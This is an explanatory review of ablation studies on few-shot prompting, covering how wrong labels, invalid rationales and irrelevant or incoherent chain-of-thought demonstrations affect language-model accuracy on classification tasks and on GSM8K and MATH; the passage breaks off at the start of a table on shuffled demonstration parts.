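# Do correct answers in few-shot chain-of-thought demonstrations matter, or only their format? Evidence from content-replacement ablations

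## What a chain-of-thought demonstration contains and how its effect is measured

A large language model continues the text it receives, so one way to set it a task is to write out a few solved examples followed by a new problem. This is called few-shot prompting. For mathematics, the examples usually include the working as well as the answer, which makes the prompt a *few-shot chain-of-thought* prompt. Such prompts have greatly improved accuracy on word problems in many models, and the natural explanation is that the model picks up a correct method from correct examples. Since 2022, researchers have tested that explanation by putting wrong answers or invalid steps in the examples, or by replacing whole solutions with strings of "xxx", and measuring how much of the accuracy remains. An experiment that removes or alters one part of a prompt is called an *ablation*.

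The broader practice goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which called it *in-context learning* and tested it on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The paper distinguished few-shot prompting, typically with 10 to 100 examples, from zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only an instruction. Neither changes the model's weights, so the examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt. A footnote left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The dispute over chain-of-thought examples is largely about that question.

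The examples in GPT-3's prompts paired each input directly with its completion. When the input is a question and the completion is its answer, this is *answer-only prompting*, and it does poorly on problems that need several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a written solution between the question and the answer. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, up from 17.9% with answer-only prompting.

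Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, a method called *zero-shot chain-of-thought*. On the same benchmark, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The natural explanation does not easily account for this result, because the model wrote out usable methods without seeing a worked one in the prompt. Eight full examples raised accuracy to 48.7%, so the single sentence achieved about four-fifths of that gain.

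### The parts of a demonstration

A *demonstration* is a solved example in a prompt (many papers say "exemplar" or "shot"). The first of the eight demonstrations written by Wei and colleagues is about a grove of trees, and later experimenters have reused it. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave it to recent models in the following form, with the question shortened here.

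| Part | In the grove demonstration |
|---|---|
| Question | A grove has 15 trees. Workers plant some more, and then it has 21. How many did they plant? |
| Rationale | There were 15 trees and later 21, "So there must have been 21 - 15 = 6." |
| Answer phrase | "So the answer is" |
| Final answer | 6, inside a typeset box |
| Template | The field names "Question" and "Answer", an instruction to reason step by step and box the result, the order of the parts, and the answer phrase |

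The question, rationale and final answer change from one demonstration to the next, while the template stays the same. Wei and colleagues' template had only the letters Q and A and the phrase "The answer is", with no instruction. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) divides the rationale into two parts, the numbers and equations used in the solution and the wording that links them. An experimenter can corrupt either part without changing the other.

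The answer phrase is part of the template, but it has its own row because it helps put the final answer where the scoring program looks for it. Kojima and colleagues needed a second prompt to extract a clean final answer from zero-shot output. Few-shot demonstrations end in a fixed phrase, and the model tends to end its own solution the same way. A demonstration can therefore raise the measured score without improving the model's reasoning.

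### GSM8K and MATH

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of problems. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people, with 1,319 of them in the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

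*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a much harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. The problems span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and every solution ends in a boxed answer that a program can compare with the model's. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

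By December 2025, frontier models had passed 90% on both sets (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Scores that high no longer distinguish between models, a condition that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls *saturation*. Saturation matters for ablations because demonstrations can add at most five points when a model already solves 95% of the problems without them. The large effects come from older or smaller models.

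### Three kinds of correctness

A demonstration can be wrong in several ways. Its final answer may be incorrect, its rationale may include steps that do not follow from the question or from earlier steps, or its final answer may not follow from its rationale. Invented variants of the grove problem, where the correct answer is 6, show how these errors combine.

| Working | Stated answer | Answer right? | Rationale valid? | Answer follows? |
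|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 − 15 = 6 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 21 − 15 = 6 | 8 | no | yes | no |
| 21 + 15 = 36, then 36 − 30 = 6 | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| 21 + 15 = 36 | 36 | no | no | yes |
| 21 + 15 = 36 | 6 | yes | no | no |
| 21 + 15 = 36 | 8 | no | no | no |

Two of the eight combinations are missing because they cannot occur. If a rationale is valid and complete, the stated answer is right exactly when it follows from the rationale. So an experimenter who replaces only the final answer of a correct demonstration with a wrong one also makes the answer inconsistent with the rationale. But an experimenter can make the rationale invalid while keeping an answer that is right and still follows from it.

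Wang and colleagues did this. In one of their demonstrations, two sisters with 32 and 42 chocolates eat 35 and have 39 left. The rewritten rationale subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to get 39. The last line gives the right answer, but the reasoning is invalid. A finding about prompts like this one (the third row) is not direct evidence about prompts in the second or fourth row, though all of them might be called "incorrect demonstrations".

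The same gap can occur in a model's output, which these benchmarks usually score only on the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. This seems rare when the answer could be any number. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers from LaMDA 137B, another Google model, and found that only one or two were right by luck. They expected lucky answers to be far more common in multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks, where flawed reasoning has a fair chance of leading to the right option.

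### What demonstrations might be doing

On one account, demonstrations *teach a method*, which the model infers and applies to the new question. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) defend a strong form of this idea in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, in which the model's attention to its examples amounts to implicit finetuning, much as if it had taken a few training steps on them.

A rival account is that demonstrations call up an ability the model already has from pre-training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this process task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning. In task recognition, examples with false details can still point the model to the right task.

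The remaining account is that demonstrations *set the output format*. Cheng and colleagues think this is their main function for both weak and strong models, though they allow that demonstrations also give weaker models some help with reasoning.

The accounts differ on what should happen when an experimenter makes the content of the demonstrations wrong or replaces it with meaningless placeholder text.

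| Account | Content made wrong | Content erased, template kept |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a method | Accuracy falls, perhaps below the score without any rationale | Accuracy falls to about the score without any rationale |
| Call up an ability | A small fall, if the content still resembles the task | A larger fall, unless the instruction is cue enough |
| Fix the format | No change | No change until the answer phrase goes too |

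Erasing content can distinguish the second account from the third, but replacing it with wrong content cannot, since wrong content should do little damage under both accounts. Only the format account predicts that the benefit should disappear once the scoring program can find an answer in whatever form the model gives it. A small loss from wrong content is evidence against the teaching account but does not quite refute it, because a model might be able to learn from examples and still fall back on its training when the examples are bad.

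"Format" can mean the structure of the whole output or only the way the final answer is presented. Wang and colleagues use the broader sense when they conclude that demonstrations may mainly specify "an output space/format", by which they mean output that proceeds in ordered steps and stays relevant to the question. In the narrower sense, a format such as a box around the final number affects only what the scoring program can read. Writing out steps also changes which problems a model can solve. When Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give bare answers instead of full solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. If demonstrations help by getting the model to reason in steps, that fits better with the view that they call up an ability. The format account is therefore clearest when it covers only the placing of the answer.

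Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, which suggests that a single model may do some of each.

### The share of gain retained

Suppose a model scores 20% without demonstrations, 60% with intact ones and 50% with altered ones. It is tempting to say that the altered prompt keeps 50/60, or 83%, of the performance. But 20 of those points never depended on the demonstrations. The more informative figure is the *share of gain retained*:

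**share of gain retained = (altered − baseline) / (intact − baseline)**

In the invented case this is 30/40, or 75%. The raw share and the share of the gain also differ in published results. Wang and colleagues report that invalid reasoning achieves "over 80-90%" of the performance of intact demonstrations under various metrics. The final-answer scores behind this on GSM8K are 15.4% with answer-only prompting, 48.5% with intact rationales and 39.5% with invalid ones. Invalid rationales therefore keep 81% of the intact score, but 73% of the gain over answer-only prompting.

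The formula needs a baseline, and there are several options. Kojima and colleagues measured three for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, where the model scored 48.7% with eight intact demonstrations. The last two columns below apply the formula to two imaginary altered prompts, which score 44.7% and 38.7%.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain from intact demonstrations | Share retained at 44.7% | Share retained at 38.7% |
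|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4 | 38.3 | 90% | 74% |
| Answer-only, eight examples | 15.6 | 33.1 | 88% | 70% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 40.7 | 8.0 | 50% | −25% |

The weaker of these prompts keeps 70% of the gain over an answer-only baseline but does worse than zero-shot chain-of-thought, which uses no demonstrations. Both comparisons are valid. The answer-only baseline keeps the questions and final answers, so comparing against it isolates what the rationales add. Comparing against zero-shot chain-of-thought measures what demonstrations add to a bare instruction, which is usually the more interesting question for a model that readily reasons in steps when told to.

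The score with intact demonstrations also depends on how the rationales are written. On LaMDA 137B, where answer-only prompting gave 6.5%, Wei and colleagues' standard rationales reached 14.3%. Rationales written independently by two co-authors for the same questions reached 15.5% and 17.6%, while a deliberately terse set by the original writer reached 11.1%. The terse set retained 59% of the standard set's gain, even though nothing in it was made wrong or erased. An ablation that retains 60% of the gain on such a model may therefore have lowered the score no more than a change of prose style would.

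The measure is not informative when intact demonstrations bring little or no gain. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues also tested, rose from 4.1% to 4.4%, or about four problems in 1,319. An altered prompt that solved four more problems than the intact one would "retain" 200% of the gain. PaLM 8B fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, so the formula would compute the share of a loss. Differences this small are well within the noise. For a score near 50%, sampling 1,319 problems alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. With the same eight demonstrations on text-davinci-002, Wei and colleagues measured 46.9% and Kojima and colleagues measured 48.7%.

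The same difficulty also arises with strong models. Cheng and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models, a 2024 family from Alibaba, generally do no better with demonstrations than with zero-shot chain-of-thought. When there is no gain, a share of it can't be calculated, and the only sound comparison is between the accuracies themselves.

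## Swapped labels in classification tasks

Researchers first tested wrong answers in demonstrations on tasks with no written reasoning. In a classification task, a model reads a text and picks a label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Each demonstration is a text with its label, so an experimenter can make it wrong by changing one word.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known of these tests in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, using two methods with each, for twelve set-ups in total. The *direct* method picks the label that is most probable given the text. The *channel* method picks the label that makes the text most probable. The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and ten for multiple choice, but used only six of them for the two largest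 models. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations.

The experiments compared three prompts for every set-up: one without demonstrations, one with correctly labelled demonstrations, and one with the same texts but labels drawn at random from the task's list. Correct labels usually did clearly better than no demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

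Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels from all to none on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL, a GPT-2 model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of its gain over no demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% in multiple choice. It lost nearly ten points in classification but still did better than without demonstrations. They concluded that, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, these models "do not learn new tasks at test time".

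### What the wrong demonstrations still supplied

If correct pairing adds so little, the gain must come from something else. Min and colleagues looked for its source by removing other parts of the demonstrations. The table uses one of their examples, a financial news item about rising revenue.

| Prompt | Text | Label | What the prompt still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Revenue rose in Finland and Sweden | positive | Everything |
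| Random labels | The same | neutral | Typical texts, label list, paired format |
| Unrelated texts | A lithograph in very good condition | neutral | Label list, paired format |
| Random English words | Revenue rose in Finland and Sweden | unanimity | Typical texts, paired format |
| Texts only | The same | none | Typical texts |
| Labels only | none | positive | Label list |

Each comparison changes one part of the demonstrations. The first replaces the task's usual texts with sentences of similar length from an outside news corpus, while the labels stay random. Performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The second replaces the task's labels with the same number of English words, attached at random. Performance fell by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, probably because a channel model never has to produce a label.

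Format here means only that each text is paired with a label. Prompts with texts alone or labels alone did about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. Keeping the pairs could preserve much of the gain from demonstrations even when either the texts or the labels were replaced with nonsense. In classification, GPT-J with the channel method kept 87% of its gain when random English words replaced the labels, and it did significantly worse with no labels at all.

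### What the averages hid

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets can hide large effects in some of them. They repeated the test on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and defined two measures. *Label-correctness sensitivity* is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to accuracy *y* against the percentage *s* of correct labels:

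**y = β₀ + β₁s**

A slope of 0.3 means that accuracy falls by 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong, or 30 points from all correct to all wrong. The *ground-truth label effect ratio*, or GLER, compares correct with random labels:

**GLER = (correct − random) / (correct − no demonstrations)**

Yoo and colleagues' ground-truth label effect ratio equals one minus the share of the gain over a zero-shot baseline that remains with random labels, limited to the range 0 to 1.

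Sensitivity averaged 0.309 in the main set-up and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across datasets. Selected accuracies show how much the cases differ. SST-2 contains film-review sentences, each with one of two labels.

| Model and dataset | No demonstrations | All wrong | Half correct | Random | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, SST-2 | 75.5 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 53.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-NeoX, SST-2 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
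| GPT-J, hate speech | 89.5 | 14.0 | 46.7 | 64.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-J, medical question pairs | 49.5 | 44.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

On SST-2, GPT-J scored 22 points lower with randomly labeled demonstrations than with no demonstrations, so its GLER is capped at 1. GPT-NeoX's GLER on the same dataset is only 0.24, but this estimate is rough. With two labels, about half of random labels are correct, so the "random" and "half correct" columns should agree on average. For GPT-NeoX they differ by 14 points, over five draws with a standard deviation of about 11.

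An average can also mislead if it includes many datasets that the models can barely handle, because those datasets make labels look unimportant. GPT-J scores barely above chance on the medical pairs even with correct labels, so wrong labels can hardly lower its accuracy. Yoo and colleagues found that datasets with low sensitivity were mostly ones that the models could hardly do at all.

Much of the collapse on the hate-speech dataset, which looks like the strongest evidence that correct labels matter, came from a change in the proportions of labels in the prompt. Most texts in that dataset are not hate speech, so making every label wrong also makes "hate" the most common label in the prompt. Always giving the dataset's more common label would score 89.5%. When the experimenters shuffled the correct labels among the texts, which breaks the pairing but keeps the proportions, GPT-J scored 87.7%,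 higher than with the labels on their original texts. The pairing matters too, because Yoo and colleagues reran the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label and still measured an average sensitivity of 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX.

The choice of demonstrations also matters. Both teams drew demonstrations at random from the training data, whereas many practical systems retrieve examples that resemble the test item. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* that such similar examples worked best across 15 models from the GPT and OPT families. With these examples, random labels significantly reduced performance on almost all the datasets they checked.

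A likely reason is that the label of a similar example is often the right answer. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on political texts in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. Retrieved examples greatly improved labelling by the open model Mistral-7B on two of three datasets. A simple program that copied the most common label among the same examples, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of that gain.

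Accuracy can also be too coarse a measure. It stays the same if a model's probability for the correct label drops from 95% to 60%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Across seven models and nine tasks, random labels almost always lowered the log likelihood wherever correct demonstrations beat guessing. For the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, they lowered it on every task. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the earlier result looked mild because it relied on accuracy-type scores, a fixed set of 16 demonstrations, mostly small models and some tasks near chance level.

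### Flipped labels are a stronger test

Whatever the metric, random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from its demonstrations. With two labels and 16 demonstrations, about eight labels will still be correct and the set contains no rule to learn, so even a model that can learn from examples may fall back on its pre-training. Consistently flipped labels do contain a rule, which contradicts the model's prior knowledge. The table gives the expected accuracy in a two-label task, scored against the true labels except in the last row, which is scored against their stand-ins.

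| Labels in the demonstrations | Model that relies only on pre-training | Model that learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | Anywhere from high to chance |
| All flipped | High | Below chance |
| Unrelated names, used consistently | Chance | High |

The all-wrong prompts used by Min and colleagues are equivalent to flipped labels only in two-label tasks. In three-label tasks, they chose each wrong label at random, so the errors followed no consistent rule.

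In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, using 16 demonstrations per class. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model had reversed most of its answers. Smaller models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50%. The original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, which Jerry Wei and colleagues interpret as the model losing its prior knowledge without adopting the opposite rule.

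The other experiment replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for every negative review and "bar" for every positive one. Pre-training doesn't connect these words to the original labels, so a model can succeed only by using the demonstrations. Accuracy fell only a little in large models but a lot in small ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM scored at chance, while the 540-billion version scored well above it.

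Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped labels that contradict the words' usual meaning. With all labels flipped, the ordinary PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models never fell below chance.

Pan and colleagues used unrelated labels to separate task learning from task recognition. They gave GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets: correct labels, random labels, and abstract ones such as digits. The abstract prompts contained no instruction, and the assignment of digits to classes changed with every test item. With larger models and more demonstrations, scores with random labels, which can reflect only recognition, stayed nearly flat, while scores with abstract labels rose. With 16 demonstrations and abstract labels, the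 largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their own results with correct labels. This also explains the small gap that Min and colleagues found, since they worked mostly with models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

Success with abstract labels does not prove that a model has learned a new concept. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise a sentiment task from the reviews and learn only that 0 stands for "negative". Kossen and colleagues ruled out more of this prior knowledge by using private messages between two of the paper's authors, which no training corpus could contain. They asked models to identify who wrote each message. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the larger LLaMA-2 models did better than the smaller ones. The models could have a general idea of authorship, but they could learn how these two people write only from the demonstrations.

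When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, predictions followed the flipped rule more often than chance, but certainty levelled off lower than with ordinary labels, even when the demonstrations filled the whole prompt. Instructions that announced the flip helped only at first. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, predictions leaned towards whichever rule had come last. The team also disputes the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Parameter count is a poor guide here in any case, since the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 behaved like a small model in tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues.

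### Newer models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) flipped the demonstration labels for eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% without demonstrations, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The averages over eight tasks were 69.5% without demonstrations, 79.3% with correct ones and 52.8% with flipped ones, so flipped demonstrations scored 16.7 points lower than none.

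The paper concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so it is always zero. The accuracies support a weaker conclusion. One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks, but with eight the model followed the new rule on about half of the SST-2 items. The effect was still growing at eight demonstrations, where the experiment stopped. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 for two-label tasks.

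The result was the opposite on one dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates. The same model scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 78.4% with correct labels and 71.6% with flipped ones. The flipped demonstrations kept 82% of the gain, about as much as in the original 2022 experiments. Because the model did poorly without demonstrations, they could raise its score a lot by showing what the task was, even with every label wrong.

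Larger models with more demonstrations followed changed labels closely. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B reports of political violence in Pakistan to sort into 12 categories, with 20 similar examples and a written definition of each category. When they reassigned labels in the examples but left the definitions alone, the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.806 to 0.430. When they reassigned the definitions as well and scored the model against the new scheme, it reached 0.793, almost as high as under the original scheme. With new definitions and old examples, it scored 0.392.

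### Why numerical answers are different

These results carry over to mathematics only in part, because a wrong label still helps reveal the list of possible answers. A glowing review labelled "negative" still shows that the task is about sentiment and which word to use for one of the two outcomes. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly small models depend on this list. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters sorted short descriptions into dog, cat, bird and fish. With eight demonstrations, accuracy was 78% to 92% when the labels were balanced and correct, 45% to 73% when they were random, and zero when all eight carried the same wrong label. In a simpler test with nonsense words as labels, the models gave the correct word "dog" a probability below 0.2%, even though the nonsense words varied. The tasks are tiny, but the results suggest that random labels do so little harm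 partly because the right answer still appears in the prompt.

A wrong number does not help in this way. If the demonstration about the grove ends in 8 instead of 6, it shows that the answer should be a number and very little else, because GSM8K has no short list of answers for the prompt to reveal. The answer to one problem is also a poor guide to the answer to the next, even when the problems are similar, so a model gains little by copying from similar demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues likewise think it plausible that correct answers in the demonstrations matter less for question answering.

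A random label is also right half the time in a two-label task, while a random number is almost never right, so a prompt with random numerical answers is nearly always entirely wrong. The numerical equivalent of flipping labels would be to change every answer by a fixed rule, such as adding 2, because random errors follow no rule. A model that learned this rule would get nearly every problem wrong, which would show that it had used the demonstrations. Unchanged accuracy with arbitrary wrong numbers is much weaker evidence about whether a model can learn from answers.

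Chain-of-thought prompts also differ from classification prompts in that their demonstrations include a rationale. In classification, the label comes directly after the text, so it is the only part of a demonstration that shows how to respond. A model that solves a word problem writes out its own steps first and can take its answer from them, regardless of the final answers in the demonstrations. Scoring also differs. Min and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed set of options, so every prediction could be scored, with or without demonstrations. With free-form solutions, even a demonstration with a wrong answer can raise the score by showing where the answer goes.

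Min and colleagues limited their claims to classification and multiple choice because a fair test on generated text would have to break the match between question and answer while keeping the answers typical of the task. An experimenter could do this for bare numerical answers by swapping them between problems. But if the demonstrations include rationales, a drop in accuracy could also come from the mismatch between the rationale and the swapped number.

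## Demonstrations with invalid reasoning or mismatched answers

Testing whether correct reasoning matters in chain-of-thought demonstrations requires corrupting the rationales while leaving the final answers unchanged. Wang and colleagues did this with text-davinci-002 on 800 problems drawn at random from the GSM8K test set. They first edited the eight demonstrations by Wei and colleagues so that each rationale restates the facts of the question before deriving anything from them, which hardly changed accuracy (48.1% before, 48.5% after). Then they rewrote all eight rationales by hand, keeping the restated facts but changing every later step so that it no longer led to the answer. They wanted more drastic errors than the isolated wrong equations, such as "5 + 4 = 7", that Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had already tried in *Text and Patterns* (2022).

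In the problem about two sisters' chocolates, the intact rationale adds Leah's 32 to her sister's 42 and subtracts the 35 they eat. The invalid one starts from the sister having 10 more than Leah, which is true but useless, and later subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same 39. In the grove problem, the invalid rationale adds 15 and 21 to get 36 trees, then divides by six workers who aren't in the problem to get the right answer. Seven of the eight rewritten demonstrations end in the right answer, while the one about lost golf balls ends in 37 instead of 33.

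Accuracy fell from 48.5% with intact rationales to 39.5% with invalid ones, a drop too large to be due to chance. On 196 problems, only one of the two chain-of-thought prompts led to a correct answer, and on 134 of these it was the intact prompt.

The model's solutions were more surprising than its score, because they looked just like the ones it wrote after intact demonstrations. When the final answer was right, the steps leading to it were nearly always valid, and when it was wrong, the mistakes were of the usual types, such as a missing step or a misread question. As Wang and colleagues point out, one could see the altered prompt as setting the task of writing invalid reasoning, a task the model failed to learn.

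This is evidence against the idea that the model infers its method from the demonstrations, but it is weaker than it first seems because the eight invalid rationales are each wrong in a different way. Like random labels in a classification task, they contain no consistent rule to learn.

### Testing the "80-90%" claim

The final-answer scores on GSM8K support only the lower end of the "over 80-90%" that Wang and colleagues report, and only as a raw ratio. The invalid prompt kept 73% of the gain over answer-only prompting. The figures above 90% come from a different measure, the share of intermediate numbers in a reference solution that also appear in the model's solution. This recall fell from 43.9% to 39.8% with the invalid prompt, which therefore kept 91% of it. Answer-only prompting produces no working to score, so there is no baseline for converting the 91% into a share of the gain.

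The experiment also covered Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require a model to combine several facts. Replacing the intact demonstrations with invalid ones lowered the F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, from 45.2 to 39.4. Answer-only prompting scored 20.6. The invalid demonstrations therefore kept 87% of the intact score and 76% of the gain over answer-only prompting. Two of the four invalid demonstrations also end in a wrong answer, so this result does not isolate the effect of invalid reasoning.

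Invalid demonstrations worked about as well as zero-shot chain-of-thought, which uses no demonstrations. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, the same model scored 40.7% with the single sentence "Let's think step by step". They used the full test set rather than a sample of 800 problems, but the two teams' scores for answer-only prompting and for intact demonstrations agree to within 0.2 points. The invalid demonstrations scored 1.2 points below the single sentence, which is within the standard error of about 1.7 points for a sample of 800.

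Intact demonstrations added about eight points to what the sentence achieved, and invalid ones added nothing. This is consistent with the finding that a model can reason well after reading invalid demonstrations, but it contradicts the suggestion that they are nearly as useful as valid ones, at least for this model. Making the reasoning invalid removed all of the demonstrations' benefit beyond getting the model to write out steps. Invalid demonstrations may help in some ways and mislead in others, so that the two effects cancel out, but the scores alone cannot show this.

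### Relevance and coherence

The invalid rationales made no sense as solutions, but they were still about Leah and chocolates, used the numbers in the question, and built each step on the one before. Wang and colleagues tested whether these properties explained the remaining accuracy.

The researchers call the numbers and equations in a rationale its *bridging objects* and the words around them its *language templates*. Bridging objects have *relevance* if they use the question's numbers, and language templates have it if they refer to the question's people, things and goal. Either part has *coherence* if it comes in the right order, so that no step depends on a later one. To remove relevance, the researchers replaced the numbers with random ones and recalculated the equations, or put the numbers into the wording of an unrelated solution. To remove coherence, they shuffled the numbers or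 the phrases. They made each change to the intact rationales, not the invalid ones.

| Demonstrations | What happens in Leah's rationale | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain over answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5 | 100% |
| Invalid reasoning | 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 | 73% |
| Numbers incoherent | Leah starts with 74, and 42 are left at the end | 35.8 | 62% |
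| Wording irrelevant | Patricia grows her hair, using Leah's numbers | 32.8 | 53% |
| Numbers irrelevant | 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5 | 37% |
| Wording incoherent | They eat chocolates before anyone has any | 25.8 | 31% |
| Both incoherent | Numbers and sentences are both out of order | 23.1 | 23% |
| Answer-only | None | 15.4 | 0% |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia grows her hair, using random numbers | 11.0 | −13% |

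The demonstrations in the bottom row keep the field names, the step-by-step style and the phrase "The answer is", and their arithmetic is correct. But the model did worse with them than with no rationales at all, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the template matters. When Wang and colleagues read 20 of its solutions, 15 had nothing to do with the question and instead discussed stock topics such as cats and dogs. The model had followed its demonstrations, where the reasoning is never about the problem posed.

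The incoherent wording had a similar effect, since 14 of 20 solutions were also in the wrong order. So the model copied the demonstrations' disorder and irrelevance but not their invalid logic. One likely reason is that disorder and irrelevance take the same form in all eight demonstrations, whereas the invalid steps share no pattern the model could continue.

Using random numbers also makes the final answer wrong for its question. The answer to Leah's problem, for example, becomes 21 instead of 39. The losses in the two rows with irrelevant numbers may therefore be partly due to wrong answers as well as irrelevance. Shuffling the numbers makes the rationale disagree with the answer. Leah's rationale ends with 42 chocolates left, but the demonstration gives 39 as the answer.

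### Models with more practice

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on three other models. Text-davinci-003 is the successor to text-davinci-002, and Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on instructions, including worked solutions to arithmetic problems.

| Demonstrations (GSM8K, %) | PaLM | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 15.0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
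| Intact | 37.0 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 31.8 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Both incoherent | 24.1 | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Both irrelevant | 16.4 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Text-davinci-003 kept 92% of its gain with invalid reasoning but lost almost all of it with irrelevant rationales. Flan-PaLM scored 63.8% with the intact prompt and higher with all seven altered ones, up to 65.8%.

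Flan-PaLM is a further-trained version of PaLM. With irrelevant rationales, PaLM lost nearly all its gain and Flan-PaLM lost none, so training on worked solutions seems to have removed the dependence on content. Demonstrations still tripled Flan-PaLM's accuracy compared with answer-only prompting, even when the rationales were irrelevant. They must have acted as a cue to write out working, and an instruction might have done this just as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test an instruction alone. They caution that a model that relies so heavily on prior knowledge may also fail to use information it needs from the prompt.

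A demonstration can also show the model how much reasoning to write. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that longer rationales raised accuracy on several datasets, even when the extra steps added no information. Incorrect rationales could still work well if they were long enough.

### Answers that contradict their rationales

In all the invalid demonstrations, including those about Leah and the grove, the final answer repeats the last number in the rationale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, tested demonstrations without that agreement. They took hand-written demonstrations and moved either the questions, the rationales or the answers to different problems, shuffling only one part at a time. The model was again text-davinci-002. They do not name the dataset in their results table,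 but the score of 91.7% with intact demonstrations matches the one they report elsewhere for MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems on which the model does far better than on GSM8K.

| Part shuffled | Rationale fits question? | Answer fits rationale? | Answer fits question? | Accuracy (%) |
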